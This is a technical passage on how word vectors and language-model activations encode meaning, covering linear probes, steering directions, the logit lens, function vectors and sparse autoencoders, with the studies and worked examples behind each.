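Researchers who use these scales answer that they can check them against data from outside the text. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues, who placed 20 social groups, such as Christians, Muslims and the unemployed, on scales of warmth and competence. A theory in social psychology predicts that groups seen as warm will not also tend to be seen as competent. The study found that the two went together, both in word vectors and in implicit association tests with people. The agreement between two such different methods is reassuring, but "friendly" and "smart" are both compliments, so both scales may partly measure whether people write well or badly of a group.

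Comparing many corpora can also be informative when individual scores are noisy. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied the association test to Wikipedia in 82 languages and to other web text in 75. Its title gives the main result. Errors in the scales could produce this pattern only if they varied with a country's wealth or culture. This is possible because the researchers translated the word lists from English, and a translated word may be rarer or have other meanings. Repeating the analysis with different lists can test for this.

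Such checks support a scale only for the kind of word it has been tested on. Grand and colleagues' intelligence scale worked for sports but failed for animals, even though the pole words and vectors were the same. Averages are also safer than individual scores. A scale that puts 65% of pairs in the right order gets about one in three wrong, which may be acceptable in a study of hundreds of occupations but not in a claim about one occupation.

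The scales are most useful where no other data exist, which is also where they are hardest to check. Garg and colleagues could compare their results for occupations with census data in every decade from 1910. For adjectives such as headstrong or fickle, they had surveys of gender stereotypes only from 1977 and 1990. The survey scores were significantly related to the vectors but explained as little as 9.5% of the variation. Any conclusion about how people described women in 1910 assumes that the adjective scale worked at least as well then as in those later decades.

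## Directions that carry meaning inside language models

Word2vec gives "bank" a single vector, whether the text is about rivers or loans. A large language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), but then revises that vector to fit the sentence. Nearly all current models are transformers, which do this in a stack of layers.

Each layer has two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier in the text, so the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" a few words before. A feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector that is already there:

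$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+a_\ell+o_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector at one position as it enters layer ℓ. Researchers call this vector an activation. The attention step adds $a_\ell$ to it, and the feed-forward step adds $o_\ell$.

After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position, λ, into a score for every word that could come next. It has an output vector γ(*y*) for each word *y*, and the score is the dot product of the two. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

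$$P(y\mid \text{text})=\frac{\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

A word whose score is 2 higher than another's is e² (about 7.4) times as likely. Skip-gram also scores word pairs with a dot product, but λ reflects the whole text so far rather than a single word.

### The vectors that enter the first layer

The fixed vectors at the start are ordinary word vectors, so researchers can test the scales from the previous section on them. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, did this with Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as kind to cruel. For each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of opposites, shortened or stretched each offset to length 1, and averaged them:

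$$d=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{w_j^{+}-w_j^{-}}{|w_j^{+}-w_j^{-}|}$$

Across the scales, the positions of 301 words correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7.

The scales also overlapped. Three patterns accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation in the scores. They would have accounted for about 11% if the 28 scales had been unrelated. The strongest pattern ran from bad to good, as it does in people's ratings. This overlap affected the models' answers. For example, moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" also made a model more likely to describe winter as kind. In the smallest model, these side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. A direction named "beauty" therefore includes some kindness, and Kozlowski and colleagues argue that this reflects how people use the words, not a defect in the vectors.

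### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to activations. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that models represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that five papers had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 had by December 2025.

The phrase covers several claims. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three of them, which for a concept such as male or female are:

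- Matching pairs share an offset. The differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) point the same way, along a vector γ<sub>*W*</sub>.
- A linear probe can read the concept. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.
- Adding a suitable vector to the activation changes this concept without changing unrelated ones.

If matching pairs share an offset, it follows that a probe can read the concept. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the sum in the softmax, so

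$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=\lambda\cdot\bigl(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\bigr)=\alpha\,\lambda\cdot\gamma_W$$

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair.

Changing the concept is harder, because the direction used to read it may be the wrong one to add. Suppose the output vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "King" and (2, 1) for "Queen". The gender offset is (1, 0) and the capitalisation offset is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of both "queen" over "king" and "King" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender without affecting capitalisation.

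Park and colleagues find such a vector by correcting for how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary:

$$\lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma_W$$

In the example, this gives (4, −4), the right direction. The correction is needed because training does not determine the angles between output vectors, as is also true of word2vec's vectors.

They tested the claims on Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using 27 concepts, most of them relations from BATS. For 26 of them, all except the relation between a thing and its parts, the pairs' offsets aligned with the average offset of the other pairs more closely than the differences between random words did. However, random words are an easier baseline to beat than the shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues used on word2vec, because offsets between two clusters of words would align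 better than random differences even if the pairs were mismatched.

Changing a concept is a more convincing test. Given "Long live the", Llama 2 ranked "king" as the most likely next word. As the researchers added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

Park and colleagues also reported that unrelated concepts lie almost at right angles after the correction. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. The right angles are weak evidence, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and the correction can push them further apart. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers,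 found right angles practically everywhere, including where they should not occur. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied the correction to their scales, the correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%.

The proofs cover only the activation just before the final step. But in most experiments, according to Lee and colleagues, reading and changing concepts works best in the middle layers, for reasons no one has fully explained. In one comparison covering traits such as flattery and truthfulness, the best layer was the 15th of 28.

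### Finding a direction in a middle layer

The most common tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a property with two values, it calculates

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where *x* is the activation, σ is the logistic function from word2vec, and training chooses the direction *w* and the number *b* so that *p* is high when the property is present. Researchers then check its accuracy on new examples.

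The result depends on which property researchers test for. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A black stone belongs to that player on Black's turns and to the opponent on White's, so black changes sign with every move along the direction the model had learned. If the researchers had tested only for colour, they might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

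A probe can also learn the wrong thing from its examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a "truth direction" that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023. A linear probe along it separated true from false statements across many topics. But if every true statement in the training examples is widely believed, a probe that detects widely held beliefs would score just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers need examples where truth and popular belief differ, such as common misconceptions.

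The difference of means is simpler. Researchers collect activations for examples with a property and for examples without it, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v=\underset{\text{with}}{\text{mean}}\;x-\underset{\text{without}}{\text{mean}}\;x$$

Subtracting the average activation for one group of sentences from the average for another gives a direction. Researchers can read this direction in an activation by taking the dot product of the two, or they can add it to an activation. The direction also includes any other average difference between the groups. Suppose the first number in an activation reflects the past tense and the second reflects historical subject matter. If past-tense sentences average (1, 0.8) and present-tense ones average (0, 0.2), the difference is (1, 0.6). A present-tense sentence about a medieval battle, at (0, 1), then has a past-tense score of 0.6 because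 of its subject matter. Writing each sentence in both tenses would remove most of this error.

The third method, the logit lens, needs no examples at all. A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It applies the model's final step to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(E\,x_\ell)$$

The rows of the matrix *E* are the output vectors γ(*y*), so the result is a list of the words the activation would produce if the model stopped there.

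Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the lens on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They gave the model Somalia and Mogadishu as an example, then asked for the capital of Poland. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. Up to layer 11, the lens produced nonsense, but the activations in those layers may still hold information in a form that the final step cannot translate. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, therefore compared the lens with a trained probe.

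### Updates that work like offsets

The switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" came from the vector that one feed-forward step added. Merullo and colleagues saved that vector and tried it on a prompt unrelated to capitals, which repeated "table mug free China" so that the model would predict "China" next. When they replaced the feed-forward updates in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model predicted "Beijing" instead. The same vector therefore led from Poland to Warsaw and from China to Beijing, as an offset between word vectors would. The model does this addition itself while answering, whereas with word2vec a person does it after training.

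It worked much less reliably on other countries. The right capital moved from about 10th to 3rd place on average but came first in only 21.3% of cases, and in about 37% the vector had no real effect. Similar vectors put the right word first in 53.5% of cases when capitalising words and 7.8% when forming past tenses. In GPT-J, a larger model, only capitalising worked well. The method also failed for relations that are not one-to-one.

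Feed-forward updates matter most when the model has to recall the answer. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feed-forward steps from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and asked it about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell by 17% when the model could copy the answer from the prompt, and by 73%, almost to zero, when the answer needed a capital letter that the prompt did not contain.

Later in 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues found vectors that do more than an offset can. They averaged the output of certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) over prompts that demonstrated a task. Adding this average while the model processed an unrelated prompt made it perform the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that adding such a vector in a late layer has almost no effect. An offset from a word to its answer should work well there,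 because little computation remains. A function vector seems instead to trigger the task, and later layers then compute the answer. A simple offset also can't handle opposites, one of the tasks, because a single vector that led from "possible" to "impossible" and back again would have to be zero.

Most of an activation may be irrelevant to the relation that researchers are testing. For example, an activation for "boat" encodes the word's spelling, capitalisation and part of speech as well as its meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried analogies such as Athens − Greece + China on activations from Llama 2, and the nearest candidate was correct 47% of the time. To isolate meaning, they took 80 attention heads that copy the sense of a word and multiplied each activation by the sum of these heads' weight matrices, which raised accuracy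 to 80%. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when prompted with five examples. Attention heads that copy exact spelling worked better for changes such as code to coding.

Feucht and colleagues did not exclude the input words as possible answers, which makes their test harder than the usual one for word vectors. But they limited the other possible answers to words from the same task, which makes it easier. Because of these differences, their 80% score is not comparable with scores on the Google test set.

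Some relations need more than an offset in any case. In 2025 Merullo and other colleagues fitted a formula that multiplies the activation for the subject by a matrix before adding a vector:

$$x_{\text{object}}=W\,x_{\text{subject}}+b$$

If *W* leaves the vector unchanged, the formula is an ordinary offset. The formula fitted relations whose words often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. This is consistent with the account in "Why the differences between word vectors line up", though the evidence so far is only correlational.

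### Arithmetic with sequences and sentences

Adding up the vectors for a set of features leaves out which feature belongs to what. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so their plain sums are equal. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models instead combine each word, the filler, with its place in the sentence, the role:

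$$h=W\,\mathrm{vec}\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Bigr)+b$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's, and "vec" means writing the results as one long list. Let *dog* be (1, 2) and *man* be (3, 1), and let the roles of subject and object be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "dog bites man" has (1, 2) in the subject's slot and (3, 1) in the object's, and "man bites dog" has the reverse, whereas simply adding the two word vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences.

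The formula also predicts when analogies should work. If two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between the two subjects in the subject role. This difference is the same whatever the verb and object are.

Zhang and McCoy first tested this on small recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. In a shortened example, 2 1 7 − 3 1 0 + 3 5 0 should give 2 5 7. The right sequence ranked first 99.2% of the time, even though the input sequences remained among the candidates. This is far better than any result for word vectors, but the task is easier because the researchers built the sequences from independent parts and both pairs swap the same symbol, 1 for 5. In "man is to woman as king is to queen", two different swaps have to match.

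Zhang and McCoy tested larger models on sentences such as "the doctor will see the lawyer". Their formula accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the vectors from three models built to represent whole sentences, and for 64 to 74% in three language models. It also helped to predict behaviour. Copying an activation from a prompt about a linguist into the same prompt about an actor can change the model's answer to "linguist". When the researchers used their formula to calculate the difference between the two activations instead of copying it, the effects across the layers of OLMo 2, an open model, were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.9998). However, every sentence followed one template and the researchers chose the roles themselves, whereas ordinary text has no such fixed list of slots.

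Minegishi and colleagues studied how a transformer comes to use an offset in the first place. They invented 20 items in two groups, where each item had a counterpart in the other group with the same relations to its neighbours. A one-layer transformer saw these relations and most of the counterparts during training, and had to work out the remaining counterparts. It first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later found the missing counterparts. By then, it was adding one vector, *f*, to get from an item to its counterpart:

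$$e_{\text{counterpart}}\approx e_{\text{item}}+f$$

With only 100 kinds of relation instead of 10,000, it never learned to do this, presumably because too many items then looked alike.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same process in two Gemma 2 models by putting a similar puzzle in the prompt. In the later layers, the activations of counterparts moved closer together as the right answer became more likely. This is weaker evidence than in the small model, where they also measured the angle between offsets, because counterparts can be close together without their offsets being parallel. They acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational.

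### Circles and curves

Some features do not lie along a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week form a circle in the activations of the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, just as the months do in word statistics. According to Lee and colleagues, other researchers have found that models represent numbers in addition problems as spirals. Some recurrent networks represent a token's position by a vector's length rather than its direction.

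A linear probe can still identify days of the week that are arranged in a circle. If each day is a point on a circle of radius 1, the dot product of an activation with Tuesday's vector is largest when the activation is at Tuesday's point, so seven such scores identify the day. Moving from one day to another by adding a vector is harder, because a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes 0.22 from the centre, where the model's activations don't normally lie.

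Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving a model's activations along a curve with moving them in a straight line. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved the activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answers passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line made the answers jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

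They also compared the distance between two activations with how much the model's answers differed. These are the correlations for four kinds of question:

| Question about | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Letters and ages have a beginning and an end, so their curves are open, but the straight line does badly there too. So a cosine or a straight-line distance can be a poor measure of how similar two activations are for the model, even when the feature is a number that goes up. Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the order of the answers to draw their curves, and that order would be difficult to know for a feature such as honesty.

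### Information that a model does not use

These cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak form, that some features are, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say of any counterexample that it wasn't one of those features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues propose testing one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer and on a named set of texts. The feature counts as linearly represented if a linear formula predicts it with an average error below a limit that the researchers set in advance:

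$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{error}(Wx+b,\;y)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

Even a feature that passes this test may not affect the model's answers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the later layers multiply the second by zero. If the second number is 1 when the user seems to be a nurse and 0 otherwise, a probe can detect this perfectly, even though the number doesn't affect any answer. Someone who saw the probe's output might wrongly conclude that the model had adapted its advice to a nurse.

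Lee and colleagues therefore treat the claim that a model uses a feature as a separate claim. To support it, researchers have to change the feature inside the model and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the example, changing the second number from 1 to 0 would not change any answer.

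## Splitting vectors into dimensions that people can name

A linear probe can only find a property that someone has thought of testing. Another way to look for what a vector contains is to list the words that score highest on each coordinate, but with ordinary word vectors these lists rarely have a clear theme. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) lists the top words on the coordinates where "mathematics" has its largest values in GloVe. One list was "intelligence, government, foreign, security", and another was "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses". A list from word2vec began with "leukemia", "enterprises" and "wingspan". Training works equally well whichever way the axes point, so nothing makes them line up with topics.

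Researchers have tried to transform the vectors into ones with more readable dimensions. They need a better test of success than whether a few word lists look sensible.

### The word intrusion test

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) designed such a test for topic models. These models describe a collection of documents as a mixture of topics and give every word a probability in each topic. A person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high one in some other topic. If the intruder weren't probable in another topic, people might spot it just because it was rare.

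When asked which word doesn't belong in the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, most people pick apple. They can only guess for the set car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire, with a one in six chance of being right. The score is the share of people who find the intruder.

For word vectors, the five words come from the top of one dimension, and the intruder comes from the bottom of that dimension but ranks high on another. Most of the studies below used only four top words, so a random guess had a one-in-five chance of picking the intruder. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls word intrusion the de facto evaluation of interpretability.

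Chang and colleagues found that a topic model can predict text well without having readable topics. They compared three kinds of model, and the one that was usually best at predicting the words of new documents had the least coherent topics.

However, the test only checks whether the few highest-ranked words on a dimension belong together, and the dimension may order the other 15,000 words in the vocabulary by something else. Participants also don't have to name the dimension, so two people can both find the intruder while having different names in mind.

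### Mostly zeros and no negative numbers

People usually describe a thing by a few properties it has and ignore the countless properties it lacks. In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, people might describe Pittsburgh by its bridges and erratic weather, but not by its lack of a Statue of Liberty. This suggests giving each word a long vector that is mostly zeros and has no negative numbers.

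Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell did this in 2012 with non-negative sparse embeddings. They started from a table of co-occurrence statistics, with a row *X<sub>w</sub>* for each word, and rebuilt each row as a weighted sum of rows from a shared dictionary *D*. The objective has this form:

$$\min_{a,\,D}\ \sum_w\Bigl(\,|X_w-a_wD|^2+\lambda\sum_j a_{w,j}\Bigr)\qquad\text{with every } a_{w,j}\ge 0$$

The weights *a<sub>w</sub>* are the new word vector. The squared term measures how badly the sum reproduces the row, and the other term charges for every weight above zero. A larger λ therefore produces more zeros and a less accurate copy. Because weights cannot be negative, the program cannot describe a word as a lot of one thing minus a lot of another. (It also has to limit the length of the dictionary's rows, or it could avoid the charge by making the weights tiny and the rows long.)

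*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) applied a similar objective to finished word vectors instead of a co-occurrence table. Three judges took intrusion tests on 25 dimensions, and their agreement with one another rose from 57% on the original vectors to 71% on the sparse ones. The items were still not easy. In one, the judges had to pick out "identity" as the intruder from a list that also contained "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine".

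SPINE, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. Here the input is a GloVe or word2vec vector with 300 numbers, and the middle layer has 1,000 units with values between 0 and 1. These 1,000 values become the new word vector. Besides the error in the copy, training penalises two other quantities:

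$$\sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h-0.15)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underset{\text{words}}{\text{mean}}\ \sum_h z_h(1-z_h)$$

where *z<sub>h</sub>* is the value of unit *h* for one word and *ρ<sub>h</sub>* is its average over all words. The left-hand penalty applies when a unit's average goes above 0.15. On its own it would allow a unit to have the value 0.15 for every word, which would say nothing about any of them. The right-hand penalty prevents this. It charges about 0.13 for a value of 0.15 and nothing for a value of 0 or 1, so the cheapest way to reach the same average is to be fully on for 15% of the words and off for the rest.

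Online workers then took intrusion tests on 300 dimensions of each set of vectors, with these results:

| Starting vectors | Original | Sparse overcomplete | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The original vectors score barely above the 20% expected from guessing. With SPINE, one active dimension for "remote" included "villages", "hamlet" and "huts", and another included "button", "click" and "keyboard".

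Tuning may explain part of the gap between the two sparse methods. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence that is known to agree with human judgements, while the older method's settings had been chosen to do well on word similarity.

The effect on accuracy depends on the task. The correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec. Accuracy at classifying questions by type rose from 83% to 88% for GloVe and from 88% to 92% for word2vec, and it also rose for sorting news about sports and about computers. On three other tasks, such as telling positive sentences from negative ones, accuracy rose with GloVe but fell with word2vec. With 2,000 or more units, the dimensions became even more coherent, but accuracy on these tasks dropped severely. At the extreme,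 each word would have its own unit, which is the local code that is perfectly readable but cannot represent similarity.

### Choosing better axes

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps all the information and changes only the axes. Engineers use it to separate the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. ICA first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, then rotates the axes until the distribution of values along each one looks as little like a bell curve as possible.

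Mixtures of independent properties look more like a bell curve than the properties themselves do. Suppose two unrelated properties each apply to 10% of words. On an axis for one of them, 90% of words are at zero. On the axis halfway between the two, only 81% are at zero, and the rest take one of two values. ICA looks for the axes that look least like a bell curve, so it would pick the original ones, although word2vec's own objective is the same for either set.

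*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) applied ICA to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors and tested both ends of every axis. Three annotators found the intruder 42% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the original axes and 20% for guessing. All three agreed on the right word in 190 of the 1,024 tests. On the original axes, they agreed on the right word in 90 tests and on a wrong word in 120.

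Most of the new axes had a recognisable group of words at only one end, so Musil and Mareček estimated that the highest achievable score was about 50%. Lucky guesses at the other end would raise that to about 60%. GPT-4 scored 51% on the test, and many axes remained unreadable by either standard.

Musil and Mareček also combined two readable axes. When they multiplied each word's score for sound by its score for animals, the top words included growl, barking and purr. Some axes were less useful as general concepts, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David, which reflects the news articles in the corpus.

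ICA should reduce accuracy only slightly, because its changes are linear and a later program with linear weights can undo them. It also preserves parallelograms, but it changes cosine similarities because the rescaling stretches some directions more than others.

### One vector for several senses

A dimension may also be hard to read because the words on it have several meanings. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but word2vec gives it only one vector. According to Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

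$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1v_{\text{clothing}}+\alpha_2v_{\text{draw}}+\dots,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{f_i}{f_1+f_2+\dots}$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the word occurs in that sense. If the clothing sense is (4, 0), the match sense is (0, 4), and three in four uses are about clothing, then "tie" is (3, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the clothing sense and 0.32 with the match sense, so a list of its nearest neighbours might contain only clothes.

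The proof starts from a version of the random-walk model that Arora and colleagues had used to explain analogies, in which a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average vector of the words around it. For "tie", that average is a weighted average of the clothing passages' average and the match passages' average, with weights set by the number of passages of each kind. Because the function is linear, the vector for "tie" combines the vectors for its two senses with the same weights.

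To test the formula, Arora and colleagues created words with two known senses by picking pairs of unrelated words and replacing every occurrence of either word in each pair with one made-up word. They then learned vectors for the made-up words. With 1,000 pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the weighted sums. The average was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when made-up words were about 90% of the vocabulary.

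Recovering the senses is harder, because (3, 1) is the sum of countless pairs of vectors. Other words narrow down the choice. If "shoe" and "jacket" also need a clothing direction, one direction can serve all three words. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a single set of directions, or atoms, from which they could build every word in the vocabulary:

$$\min_{A,\,\alpha}\ \sum_w\Bigl|v_w-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}A_j\Bigr|^2\qquad\text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero } \alpha_{w,j} \text{ per word}$$

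This method, called sparse coding, alternates between finding the best few atoms for each word and adjusting the atoms to fit the words that use them. About 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word, worked best. Allowing more than five per word mostly added atoms with small weights, which were indistinguishable from noise.

The nearest words to one atom of "tie" were trousers, blouse and waistcoat. Another atom was close to scoreline and goalless, and another to wires and cables. The fifth was mistakenly close to operatic and soprano, a common kind of error in a word's last atom or two. Arora and colleagues discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless.

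In a test of these senses called the police lineup, the program was given a word such as "bat" and 20 senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick out the word's true senses. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as non-native speakers of English. Starting from non-negative sparse embeddings instead lowered these figures by 25 and 28 percentage points, which suggests that making the dimensions readable had made the vectors less useful for this task.

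### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model's activations pose the same problem on a larger scale. A model can represent more features than an activation has numbers by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition, and it works as long as only a few features are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to identify those few. Like sparse coding, it rebuilds each vector from a few atoms, but it learns a formula for choosing them, so it does not need a new search for each activation.

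Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a version that many researchers now use:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b,\qquad \text{loss}=|x-\hat x|^2$$

Here *x* is the activation and *b* is a learned vector that the SAE subtracts from *x* before encoding. The encoder, *W*<sub>enc</sub>, gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, *W*<sub>dec</sub>, holds one direction for each feature. The copy $\hat x$ is the sum of the chosen directions, each multiplied by its score, plus *b*. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and *b* to make the copy more accurate.

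For example, suppose the activation at "tie" in a report of a match is (3, 0.2, 2), *k* is 2, *b* is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder:

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| sport | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| clothing | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| past tense | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| music | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.2 | 0 |

The copy is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2), and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The dictionary has four features for only three numbers, so music has to overlap with sport and past tense. The names in the table are there to help the reader, but an SAE produces only numbered directions, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

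Earlier SAEs set negative scores to zero and, instead of using TopK, added a penalty of λ times the sum of the scores, much like the one in non-negative sparse embeddings. This penalty also shrinks the scores of features that are present, which makes the reconstructed vector less accurate. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active features directly.

### From small models to millions of features

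In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and a separate group including Hoagy Cunningham showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could find readable features in language models. Most of this early work used small models and fairly small dictionaries.

The dictionaries grew quickly in 2024. Adly Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of them responded to anything in 10 million tokens of text, and the rest were considered dead. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They kept dead features to 7% by initially setting the encoder's directions to match the decoder's and by training dead features on what the active ones failed to explain. Without such measures, up to 90% of features in their tests were dead.

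Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Outside researchers could test its dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

### What the copy leaves out

Even the dictionary of 16 million features did not capture everything in GPT-4's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's copies, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. An older measure gives the same SAE a nearly perfect score of 98.2%, because it compares using the copies with setting the whole activation to zero, which ruins the model's predictions.

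A more accurate copy of the activations is not always more informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce every activation perfectly, using a single feature for each one, but people would learn nothing from it about how activations are related.

Some of the information in a copy may be in how strongly a feature is active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that responded to comments in Python code when it was strongly active and to all sorts of text when it was weakly active. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would miss this. Quirke and colleagues tried setting the strength of every active feature to 1. They mostly tested this on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict what a feed-forward step will add. The average feature became easier to interpret, but the copies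 became less accurate, and some features were now active on more than half of all tokens, with no discernible meaning. When they gave frequent features more weight in the average, the gain in interpretability disappeared, so the unreadable information seems to have moved into those features.

### Features that split or absorb each other

A larger dictionary often splits a feature into narrower ones, such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry". Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 with one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a small l. Such splits do little harm because both features are easy to recognise and people can add them together.

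The same researchers found a more serious problem, feature absorption. One feature appeared to respond to tokens that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". Instead, a separate feature for the word "short" activated, and its direction included some of the direction for starting with S. When Chanin and colleagues removed this component, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Anyone relying on the S feature would have wrongly concluded that the model had not learned that "short" starts with S.

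Sparsity causes this. Suppose the direction for starting with S is (1, 0) and the direction for "short" is (0, 1). The activation for "short" is then (1, 1), because the word also starts with S. A dictionary with these two directions has to use both, each with a strength of 1. A dictionary that replaces (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71) uses only that direction, with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses one feature instead of two, and its penalty applies to a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, even though it is harder to interpret.

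Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the first absorbed the second. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested on real models, and more of it in larger or sparser dictionaries. No SAE feature recognised first letters as well as a linear probe did.

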